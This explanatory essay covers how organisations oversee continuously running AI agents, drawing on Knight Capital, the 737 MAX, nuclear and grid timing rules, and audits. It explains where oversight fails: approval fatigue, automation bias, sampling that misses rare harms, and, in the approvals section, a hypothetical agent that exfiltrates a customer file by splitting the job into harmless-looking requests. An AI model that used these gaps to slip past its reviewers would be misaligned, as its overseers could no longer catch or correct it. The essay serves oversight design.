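# Overseeing AI systems that run continuously: routine supervision and emergency response

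## Background: fast automated decisions and two ways of overseeing them

A continuously operating system is an AI system that keeps making decisions without waiting for a person to start or approve each one. Examples include programs that trade shares all day, driverless cars, and the software agents that some companies leave to write and test code overnight. The institutions that run these systems are still responsible for what happens. They oversee the systems through routine supervision, which follows a schedule or standing procedure, and emergency response, which begins when something is going wrong.

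A trading program can place an order, register a price change and cancel the order within a thousandth of a second, so it may make thousands of decisions before a person watching a screen notices the first. A driverless car corrects its steering and braking many times a second, and a passenger notices a correction only after the car has moved. Software agents are slower. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own steps and tool use, repeatedly planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. A person could keep up with one such agent, but not with many at once. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of runs. Even ten million would average more than 65,000 runs a day, each with many separate actions.

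Hiring more people to watch would not fully solve this, because a person can see a decision without understanding it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) give the example of a language model that changes the code of a complex software system. Automated tests can check the change, but a person watching it often cannot tell what it will affect, since even the system's developers often do not know. Manheim and Homewood also mention a car's fuel injection, which works too quickly for anyone to supervise in action, so engineers set its limits beforehand.

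### Where the person stands

Routine supervision is scheduled or standing oversight, such as approvals, sampled reviews, trend reports and audits. Emergency response is action under time pressure to stop or limit harm that has begun or is about to begin. At a trading firm, a weekly review of the trading program's losses is routine supervision, and cutting the program's connection to the exchange during a runaway buying spree is emergency response. The firm chooses how often to hold the review, but how long it has to cut the connection depends on how fast the losses grow. The time between the start of a fault and serious harm is the time budget.

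Human overseers can be more or less involved in a system's decisions. Someone "in the loop" approves each decision before it takes effect, while someone "on the loop" watches the system act and can step in. A less involved overseer only sets the rules (what the system may access, how much it may spend, when it must stop and ask) and perhaps reads the records later.

Software agents use all of these arrangements, sometimes in one product. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes some that pause for confirmation before every consequential action and others whose results a person inspects before the work continues. Others run freely until a warning sign, such as an irreversible step or low confidence, makes them stop and ask. Operators can choose a different arrangement for each tool and task. Of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026),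 a survey of deployed agents, five had a "watch mode" in which a user follows critical actions live.

A firm's actual level of human oversight may differ from its stated one. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if the required human approvals are a formality, an agent is more autonomous than the firm's policy states. The paper recommends checking how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice wrong proposals that testers have inserted. People also move from one form of oversight to another as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports figures from Anthropic's study of people using its coding tool, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the tool approve everything automatically about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

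People close to a decision do not always have power over it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, regards real-time oversight as the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before a decision takes effect. But its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against assuming that the person has the authority to do so. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

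### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood distinguish between "control" and "oversight", terms that laws and standards often use interchangeably. They define control as the operational work of preventing failures through technical and managerial means, either before the system runs or while it is running. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance, and involves detecting failures, repairing the damage and giving organisations reasons to avoid the next one. For example, a dose limit in a hospital's infusion pump is control, while the hospital's review of last month's dosing errors is oversight.

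Manheim and Homewood then divide oversight into active and passive forms. In active oversight, a person monitors the system in real time, ready to intervene or fix what has gone wrong. In passive oversight, nobody watches continuously, though an anomaly detector may alert someone. The alert prevents harm only if that person can stop or change the system, so they hold that preventive oversight always requires control. Passive oversight may be enough by itself where people can easily undo an error, as when a bank discovers a fraudulent payment in time to reverse it, but a bank cannot reverse a leak of its customers' records.

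Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that the boundary between control and oversight is not sharp. A factory line with a human quality inspector can count as a machine with an overseer or as a single system with a person in the loop, and they leave that choice to management. The distinction also does not match the one between routine supervision and emergency response. Approving every payment is routine supervision, but it is also control, because no payment goes out without approval. An inquiry after a shutdown is oversight, even though an emergency led to it. Emergency response is useless without control, while much routine supervision consists of oversight alone.

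### Three layers of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use "oversight" more broadly, to cover both monitoring and intervention. Their framework, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, splits oversight into at least three layers according to what people watch and what they can change.

| Layer | What people watch | What they can change | Example in a hospital |
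|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Single outputs, as they appear | They halt, correct or override an output before it does harm | A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient |
| Systemic | Patterns over many cases, often across days or weeks | They retrain or redesign the system, or alter the task, the staff's roles or the organisation | A designer notices the model's performance drifting and retrains it |
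| Compliance | Whether the system's use meets legal and contractual duties | They enforce those duties | A compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining |

Some problems show up in only one layer. A hiring program may turn down each applicant for a plausible reason and still treat one group unfairly, which people can detect only by comparing many decisions. A good monthly average can hide one missed brain haemorrhage. People at each layer therefore have to report problems to the others. In the radiology case that Gaube and colleagues work through, the radiologist overrides a wrong result and a clinical safety officer looks for a pattern in such errors. A governance committee can then restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions. One person may hold several roles, as the radiologist does by both using the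 tool and overseeing it. When the researchers applied their scheme to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

This is a conceptual scheme that its creators tried out on four worked cases, without measuring whether organisations with all three layers suffer less harm. They also concede that real-time oversight, the layer they mainly write about, may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which might need guardrails before deployment. This limitation matters a great deal for a fleet of software agents, because real-time oversight lets a person catch a single bad action before it does harm. Without it, machine-enforced limits would have to prevent that harm.

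### Routine, high-tempo and emergency modes

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how some organisations change when events speed up. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that accidents are inevitable in complex technologies whose parts affect one another quickly. The Berkeley group looked for organisations that ran such technologies with very few accidents, and chose US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the power company Pacific Gas and Electric.

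They found that the same organisation used different authority structures at different times. In routine operation, decisions followed the hierarchy. In high-tempo operation, when decisions came too fast for the normal chain of approval, whoever had the relevant expertise made them, regardless of rank. Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the same shift happened in emergencies. La Porte and Paula Consolini, writing in 1991, treated the emergency mode as a separate pattern, in which people carry out duties they have rehearsed.

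Events on the flight deck could happen too quickly for an appeal to a superior, so even the lowest-ranking sailor had the authority and the obligation to suspend flight operations immediately. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, report that superiors might review or criticise the decision later, but did not punish a sailor for being wrong and often congratulated one who was right. One senior officer compared the changing structures to "overlays" on the formal organisation, and many officers switched roles several times in a day's flying. Rank still mattered, for instance when units planned the next day's flights, which they settled by argument except in rare deadlocks, when they used a direct order.

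The researchers learned this first-hand. They followed two carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea, and Roberts also observed the first sea trials of a third. Roberts recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use because the team did not yet know enough about such organisations to ask the right questions. Such close observation is good evidence that an organisation can change its structure of authority as the tempo changes, but much weaker evidence that the change is what keeps people safe.

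Roberts concedes that most research in this tradition "selects on the dependent variable". Researchers pick organisations because they seem reliable, so they cannot tell whether less reliable ones have the same habits. The team also studied parts of organisations, such as flight operations, which may not resemble the rest of the ship or the Navy. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, offer a rival explanation from engineering. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers built in slack. The designers divided the sky into sectors with controlled handovers, and they keep aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it matters. Carriers also had slack during the fieldwork, which took place in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert an aircraft.

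Better equipment may explain part of the fall in US Navy aircraft losses, which Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* puts at 776 in 1954 and seven in 2015. Carriers gained angled decks and better landing aids after the Second World War. The totals also don't account for how much the Navy flew. Training mattered too. When one ship cut its preparation by two weeks, Rochlin and colleagues judged the risks to crew and equipment visibly higher.

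If the flight deck's success came mostly from its slack, a company that copied only its rule about stopping would gain little. A safer conclusion is that an organisation can decide in advance who may stop what, and can waive its usual approvals when there is no time for them. The comparison is also limited because a sailor on the deck could see the aircraft directly, while the person in charge of a thousand software agents relies on a dashboard.

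### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's software agents carry out 1,000,000 actions a day, or about 12 every second. An action might be running a command, editing a file, sending a message or paying an invoice. Ten of the million are seriously harmful, such as deleting a customer's records or publishing a password, and nothing labels them in advance. One occurs every two hours and 24 minutes on average, although a single fault could produce all ten within a second.

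The company is imaginary, but its volume is realistic. At 65,000 runs a day, the low estimate for OpenAI's internal coding agents, some 15 actions per run would be enough to reach it. The rate of harm is an assumption, which can be compared with the rate of serious errors on aircraft carriers. Each time an aircraft lands on a carrier, crews must set four engines that control the arresting cables, and a badly wrong setting can lead to the loss of the aircraft. Experienced deck officers and chiefs told Rochlin and colleagues that perhaps six or seven such serious errors had occurred in the whole fleet in twenty years, from which the researchers estimated a rate of about one in a million. The company's agents are assumed to do serious harm at ten times that rate. The number of actions they take in one day is also about the same as the number of engine settings the Enterprise's crews had made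 for all the ship's landings up to April 1987.

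## How much time there is to intervene

Suppose a fault at the software company with a million actions a day sets its agents deleting customer records. A monitor has to notice, a person or a program has to choose a response, and the response has to take effect. An intervention prevents harm only if all three fit inside the time budget:

**detection time + decision time + action time < time from fault to harm**

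Detection time runs from the start of the fault to the first alert. Decision time runs from the alert to the order to act, and includes any time people spend looking for the cause or someone with the authority to decide. Action time runs from the order until the damage stops, which may be well after someone presses the stop button.

In a plane crash the harm comes all at once, so a response that arrives late achieves nothing. Other harm accumulates, and a late response still saves something. In that case:

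**loss ≈ rate of harm × (detection time + decision time + action time)**

If the harm begins some time after the fault, that delay is subtracted from the sum. The American Nuclear Society gave a simple example when it clarified its standard for alarms that detect accidental chain reactions (ANS, 1981). Someone two metres from an accident that gives off 20 rads of radiation a minute receives slightly more than 20 rads if the alarm takes a minute to sound. A well-designed alarm sounds within half a second, when the dose is still below 0.2 rads. At the software company, agents that take ten minutes to stop will carry out nearly 7,000 more actions in that time.

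The formula treats the rate as constant, which it may not be. A fault can spread, and a mistaken repair can speed it up.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router made trades that nobody had asked for, and Knight lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened.

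In the days before the failure, Knight had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped the function when an order was complete, and had not retested the function afterward. When customers' orders arrived with the signal set, the eighth server kept sending orders to the market even after the customers' orders had been filled. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

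Knight's $460 million loss, spread over 45 minutes of trading, averages roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved some $409 million. The actual loss from the first five minutes may have been higher or lower, because the SEC gives only the total, which Knight lost on the shares it was left holding.

Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts when the market opened, so detection took little of the 45 minutes. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, bought and sold combined, so at the average rate it would have passed $2 million in about a second. The screen staff used to monitor risk did not show the limits or raise alerts,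 and it lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight spent most of the time deciding what to do. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading, and the firm had no procedure for when to disconnect it. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made things worse by triggering the old function there too.

Knight also had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that identified the router and included the error "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault.

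People therefore had much longer than 45 minutes to intervene. The server had been faulty since the installation, and the SEC judged that a written rule requiring a second check of it could have prevented the losses. The e-mails arrived almost an hour and a half before the market opened. After the opening, even a firm that stopped trading within a minute would have lost about $10 million at the average rate. People could have dealt with this fault with little effort through routine supervision, but once it became an emergency, only an automatic limit could have kept the loss small.

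### Timing rules for cars and reactors

Before a vehicle goes on sale, car makers check that it can respond to a fault in the time available. In ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, this time is called the "fault-tolerant time interval". It is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The time the car takes to detect the fault and the time it takes to react must add up to less than this interval.

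Suppose a steering fault could push a car out of its lane in 200 milliseconds. If the software checks for the fault every 50 milliseconds and needs another 100 to cut power to the steering motor, the response takes at most 150 milliseconds, which is fast enough. Almost none of that time is spent deciding what to do, because the engineers decided that when they designed the car. The total also leaves out the driver, who would need seconds to take over.

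Nuclear faults can develop more slowly, so designers have to decide when they can count on a person to act. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 set minimum times for this, which were not estimates of how fast operators work. The 1994 version, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, had separate intervals for diagnosing a fault and for acting on it. A plant's design had to provide at least these times before its safety analysis could count on an operator's action, according to the summary on GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards.

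Fixed times are easy to apply but hard to justify. In 1995 advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opposed using the standard to decide when to automate, because its technical basis was not available for review. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating, validating and documenting the time each manual action requires.

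Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still advises its inspectors that automatic systems should handle any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes (*Early initiation of safety systems*, 2024). The 30 minutes start when the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed. During that time, operators may start a safety system themselves, but the design should prevent them from switching off one that is working correctly.

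ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes do not come from a systematic study of how long operators need. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and facing many alarms at once. In a 1982 analysis of the same issue, *Item B-17*, NRC staff assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail once in 100 in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on. The staff called their analysis very uncertain, but these rough assumptions show why regulators might prefer automatic controls even where a person would be fast enough.

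ONR accepts exceptions. A crane driver can respond to an alarm in much less than half an hour because the driver is already paying attention and the right response is always to stop the crane. A person watching a thousand software agents, however, faces many possible faults, and no single response suits them all.

#### Time available and time required

A fixed minimum does not show whether a particular crew can do a particular job. The NRC's 2007 guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, explains how to check this for work outside the control room during a fire, such as closing a valve by hand. The plant times a drill from when someone detects the fire until the crew has diagnosed the problem, collected equipment, travelled to the location, acted and confirmed that the action worked. This time, plus a margin, must not exceed the time before the plant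 can no longer reach and hold a safe shutdown.

The guide separates feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that an action is feasible. The action is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high rate of success. A drill cannot fully establish reliability, since a real fire may bring smoke, a locked door or a stiff valve wheel.

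In 2004 the NRC asked six specialists how large the time margin should be. In one case, they assumed that a set of valve and breaker operations took 24 minutes in a drill, and their estimates for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. After several such cases, they agreed that the time available should be at least double the drill time. The NRC abandoned the rule it had wanted this figure for, and the guide presents the figure as an illustration, not a requirement.

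A standard formula shows what doubling achieves. *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, published by Fire Engineering, gives the probability that a crew fails to respond in time as:

**P = 1 − Φ(ln(T / T½) / σ)**

T is the time left for diagnosis and decision after subtracting the time needed for the physical work, and T½ is the time the median crew needs. σ measures how much crews differ, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If T equals T½, half of all crews are too late. If T is twice T½, about 4% are too late when σ is 0.4, but about 19% are when σ is 0.8. A company that knows only its average response time therefore cannot tell how often it will miss the deadline.

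Plant owners sometimes claim that their staff can respond in time without having fully tested it. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warned that more plants had recently begun to count on people in place of automatic systems. At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, the owner allowed operators 11.3 minutes to switch the source of emergency cooling water after a small leak. The plant's simulator could not reproduce the worst case, in which a valve would fail to close by itself. The owner had also left plausible operator errors out of its analysis.

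### Boeing's assumption about pilots

Boeing made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX. A system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. Faulty sensor readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

When Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS acting by mistake, it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond immediately. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the part of the tail that controls the aircraft's pitch, as MCAS would. It had not simulated the faulty sensor, so the test pilots never experienced the other warnings that came with it. On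 the real flights, the control column shook and alerts appeared for conflicting speed and altitude readings, but none of these warnings pointed the pilots to the right checklist.

Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds, according to a congressional inquiry quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. CBS News reported that the inquiry's findings, published in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, include a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Six internal reports recorded the outcome, but Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

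On the two fatal flights, the first nose-down movement lasted nine or ten seconds. A pilot as slow as the one in the test would have responded after it ended. Doubling the tested response time, as the NRC's specialists advised for fires, would have meant allowing pilots more than 20 seconds to respond.

The assumption also affected the design. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, it was one of the reasons Boeing rated the failure "major", a less severe category. The NTSB explains that these ratings determine the safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training. The optimistic figure for human reaction time therefore made extra protection look unnecessary. The design had other flaws too, since MCAS could act on a single sensor and start again five seconds after a pilot had corrected it.

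The NTSB compared three flights, including the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the fatal one. On that earlier flight, the captain switched off the motor that moved the tail, and the crew flew on by hand and landed. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the switches, but the nose was already so far down that they had to keep pulling back on the controls. From the flight data, the motor appears to have been back on shortly before the crash. By the NRC's definitions, an action that succeeded on one flight in three was feasible but not reliable. The NTSB stressed that it was questioning the assumptions, not analysing the pilots' actions.

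The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The main ones were that manufacturers should reassess any airliner for which they had assumed an immediate and correct response, considering every alert the crew might face, and that the FAA should develop methods for testing such assumptions. The NTSB also wanted cockpit tools that show pilots which action is most urgent. A company would repeat Boeing's mistake if it tested its response to a runaway software agent by sending one clear alert to an engineer who was expecting it.

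### How electricity grids divide the work

Where no single responder is both fast and well informed, several can act in turn, as they do on electricity grids. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and when a large power station fails, the frequency of the current starts to fall from its normal value (50 hertz in Europe). If it falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage and the whole grid can collapse.

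For the first few seconds, the momentum of spinning generators slows the fall in frequency. Power stations and batteries that measure the frequency themselves then raise their output, and in continental Europe they must deliver their full reserve within 30 seconds. Over the next few minutes, a central controller automatically orders more power. Control-room staff bring in further reserves by hand, aiming to restore the normal frequency within about 15 minutes. Over months and years, grid companies and regulators decide how much reserve to keep and investigate what went wrong.

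When a power station fails, the automatic reserves hold the frequency steady long enough for staff to work out what has happened, but they do not repair the station. The staff's work then frees the reserves for the next failure.

Britain needed every layer of response on 9 August 2019, when a gas-fired power station and an offshore wind farm lost output almost together after a lightning strike. The loss was larger than the reserve, and when the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, automatic relays cut off about 1.1 million customers. Control-room staff restored the frequency to normal in about five minutes, and all the customers had power again within 45 minutes. The energy regulator, Ofgem, spent months investigating. If the relays had needed a person's approval, the frequency would probably have fallen further and many more people could have lost power.

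Grid operators can tell how serious a problem is from one number, the grid's frequency, which every power station can measure. Companies running AI agents have no equivalent measure of how much harm their agents are doing, so it is harder for them to decide when the automatic layer should act.

### When the time to harm is unknown

These calculations require knowing the time to harm, which may be unknown for a new AI system. Engineers can calculate how fast a reactor heats up, but not how long a password published by a software agent will go unnoticed. A thief might use it within a minute or never find it. The time to harm may also depend on abilities that the system's developers have not yet discovered.

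When the time available is unknown, the usual answer is to use conservative defaults. The NRC tells analysts to use the shortest time that the possible failures could leave, because an overestimate could make an inadequate response look safe. ONR advises designers to begin with cautious assumptions based on similar systems, test them as the design matures, and change the design if the assumptions were not cautious enough. For a new AI agent, this would mean starting with narrow permissions and automatic limits, and allowing more freedom after the company has timed its own response in realistic drills.

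This is a reasonable place to start, but a new AI system may have no close predecessor on which to base the cautious assumption. An automatic limit also responds only to the conditions that somebody thought to specify. Stopping can do harm too. During the British power cut, some trains shut themselves down to protect their equipment and could not restart until a technician arrived, which left passengers stranded for hours.

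A company can often build a delay of its choosing into the system, so that it doesn't have to guess how long it has to intervene before harm occurs. If it keeps deleted records for 30 days, it has up to 30 days to discover a wrongful deletion, however fast the agents work. If it holds large payments for an hour, staff have an hour to cancel them. These delays make the service slower, and they don't help with steering a car or with data that has already leaked.

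Reversibility therefore matters as much as speed. In the table below, "machine" means an automatic limit or safety system, "operator" means a person on duty, and "institution" means the managers and regulators who set rules and review results. The times are illustrative.

| Hazard | Time budget | Can people undo the harm? | Who has to stop it | What the others do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering fault in a driverless car | Under a second | No | Machine | The institution approves the design and investigates crashes |
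| Runaway trading program | Seconds | Only at a cost | Machine | The operator finds the cause; the institution sets the loss limit |
| Software agent about to publish customer records | Seconds, unless the system holds the action | No | Machine, by holding the action | The operator approves or refuses it |
| Sudden loss of a power station | Seconds for the grid, minutes for the reserves | Mostly | Machine, then operator | The institution decides how much reserve to keep |
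| Fire near a reactor's cooling equipment | Minutes to hours | Not once the core is damaged | Machine, then operator | The institution requires timed drills |
| Fraudulent payment that a bank can still recall | Hours | Yes, until the deadline | Operator | The machine flags unusual payments |
| Wrongful deletion of records with a 30-day backup | Days | Yes | Operator | The institution checks that the backups work |
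| Hiring program that treats one group unfairly | Months | In part | Institution | The operator reports complaints |
| Fault of an unfamiliar kind in a new AI system | Unknown | Assume not | Machine, until tests justify relying on a person | The operator runs drills; the institution reviews the results |

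## Routine supervision: approvals, sampling and audits

Holding large payments for an hour, or keeping deleted records for 30 days, helps a company only if somebody uses the delay to check what the system has done. Routine supervision is how the company organises this checking. People may approve an action before it happens, read a random sample of past actions, compare figures over weeks or months, or bring in outsiders to examine the system and the company running it.

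### Approving actions one at a time

An agent that needs approval stops and shows a person what it proposes to do, such as running a command that deletes a folder. The person accepts, changes or refuses the proposal, and the software records the answer. Because the agent waits for this answer before acting, the reviewer can prevent even the first harmful action, which someone who only reads the records afterwards can't do.

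Labour limits how many actions people can approve. At ten seconds each, approving all of the software company's million daily actions would take about 2,800 hours, or 350 people working eight-hour shifts. If the company sent only one action in a hundred for approval, ten or eleven people could spend half a minute on each. The rule that selects those actions would then matter as much as the reviewers, because they would never see a harmful action that the rule doesn't select.

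Reviewers can also miss harm that an agent spreads over several requests. The agent might ask to read a customer file, then to compress it, then to upload the archive to an outside address. Each request could look reasonable, especially if a different person reviews each one.

Most requests are harmless, so reviewers get used to saying yes. If ten requests in a million are harmful, someone who approves everything without reading it is right 99.999% of the time. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure does not prove carelessness. Anthropic was still worried that people would stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue, and built a program to decide many of the requests instead.

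Users also stop asking to be consulted, as the rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users showed. The same Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that these users also interrupt the tool more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to a switch from approving each step to watching and intervening when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but some of the increase may arise because users who approve each step can stop the tool by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. The interruption rates also don't measure how many mistakes users missed.

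### What reviewers overlook

People tend to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students in a simple flight simulation had to respond to events shown on gauges, and some had a computer aid that was usually right. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, although their gauges showed the event just as clearly. Professionals are also susceptible. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when they had the information to catch the computer's mistake.

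Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study described by the EDPS, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

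A program can therefore make a decision in practice even when a person formally has the final say. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation". Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers decided what to do with each suspect, but they often followed the rating. Some reviewers hesitate to overrule a program because they fear the consequences if it was right. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises institutions to design their oversight as if the system were acting alone.

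Attention declines over time even when no computer is making suggestions. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and then the rate levelled off.

Rare faults are even harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The software company's harmful actions are a thousand times rarer than the tools in that second case. Reading code differs from looking at pictures, so the 30% figure may not carry over, but a reviewer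 who has seen thousands of harmless requests in a row also has reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

### Sampling past actions

A company can have people closely review a random sample of actions after they happen, instead of checking every one. The reviewers see each action, what led to it and often its result. They list the failures they find and estimate how common such failures are. The sample has to be random, because reviewers who choose only actions that look suspicious cannot estimate the failure rate among the rest.

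A short calculation gives the number of reviews required. If a proportion *p* of actions fail, the chance that one randomly chosen action is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that second figure must be 5%, which gives:

**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)**

For small *p*, this is about 3 divided by *p*. The table applies it to the company's million actions a day and allows one minute per review.

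| Failure rate | Failures per day | Reviews for a 95% chance of seeing one | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 29 | Half an hour |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | About 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | About 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | About 300,000 | 5,000 hours |

The company would need about 625 full-time reviewers to find one of its ten seriously harmful actions on the day it happened. If there are always exactly ten in the day's million, about 259,000 reviews are enough, which reduces the staffing only slightly. A more realistic team reading 1,000 actions a day would find a harmful one about once every 100 days.

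Many failures can also go undetected even when a sample contains none. If reviewers read 300 actions and find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. For this company, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 failures a day.

The formula assumes that failures occur independently and that reviewers recognise them, but both assumptions may be false. Suppose the agents work in 65,000 separate runs, reviewers read whole runs, and a single faulty run causes all ten harmful actions. The reviewers would then have to read 95% of the runs for a 95% chance of finding the faulty one. If reviewers overlook 30% of the failures they review, as Wolfe's volunteers did, the number of reviews needed rises from 300,000 to about 428,000.

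Sampling finds common faults that a reviewer can recognise from individual records, such as an agent that skips a required test in one change out of fifty. It can catch them in time if each instance does only minor or reversible damage. It is a poor way to find rare disasters, so a company needs to know where to look for them.

### Reviewing trends and drift

Some faults become visible only across many records. To find them, staff choose a few measures, such as the share of actions that people later reverse or the number of complaints per thousand customers. They establish the normal level of each measure, then compare new figures with it every week or month for each type of task or group of people. When a figure changes, somebody has to find out whether the system has changed, its users have changed, or the company has started counting differently. The company may then decide to retrain,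 restrict or withdraw the system.

A model can get worse even if nobody changes it, because conditions no longer match the data its developers trained it on. Engineers call this drift, and it can happen quickly. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a University of Michigan hospital that used a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the Covid-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients, the model began raising false alerts, and the hospital switched it off in April 2020.

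A slower change takes time to distinguish from chance. Suppose people normally reverse 2% of the actions of the software company's agents, and the company checks a random 1,000 actions a day. On most days, chance alone will move the reversal rate by up to about 0.9 percentage points either way, so a rise to 2.5% would be easy to dismiss. Over a month of 30,000 checks, the margin shrinks to less than 0.2 points and the rise is clear. By then, the agents will have taken about 150,000 more faulty actions than usual.

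Trend reviews therefore suit harm that builds up gradually, including harm from the hiring program that treats one group unfairly. They miss a fault present from the start, because staff will have recorded it as the normal level. They also miss the ten disasters in a million, because these barely affect any average. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and a monthly chart does neither unless someone has the authority and time to act on it.

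### Audits by outsiders

The people who do this checking usually work for the company whose system they check. Outside auditors have less reason to accept the company's account. They agree on questions with the company, read its documents and records, interview staff and run their own tests. They then judge whether the evidence supports the company's claims, and often produce a public report.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, ran a pilot of this kind at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR was looking for risks from agents that the companies used internally, because the public would otherwise have had little way to judge those risks.

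Outside readers can also find weaknesses in a company's argument. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI automating its own research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The two later disagreed about the models Anthropic had in July. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought that the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. METR published this review on 5 November, nearly four months after the July date it concerned. Audits can therefore improve the next decision about a model, but they are too slow to interrupt a fault.

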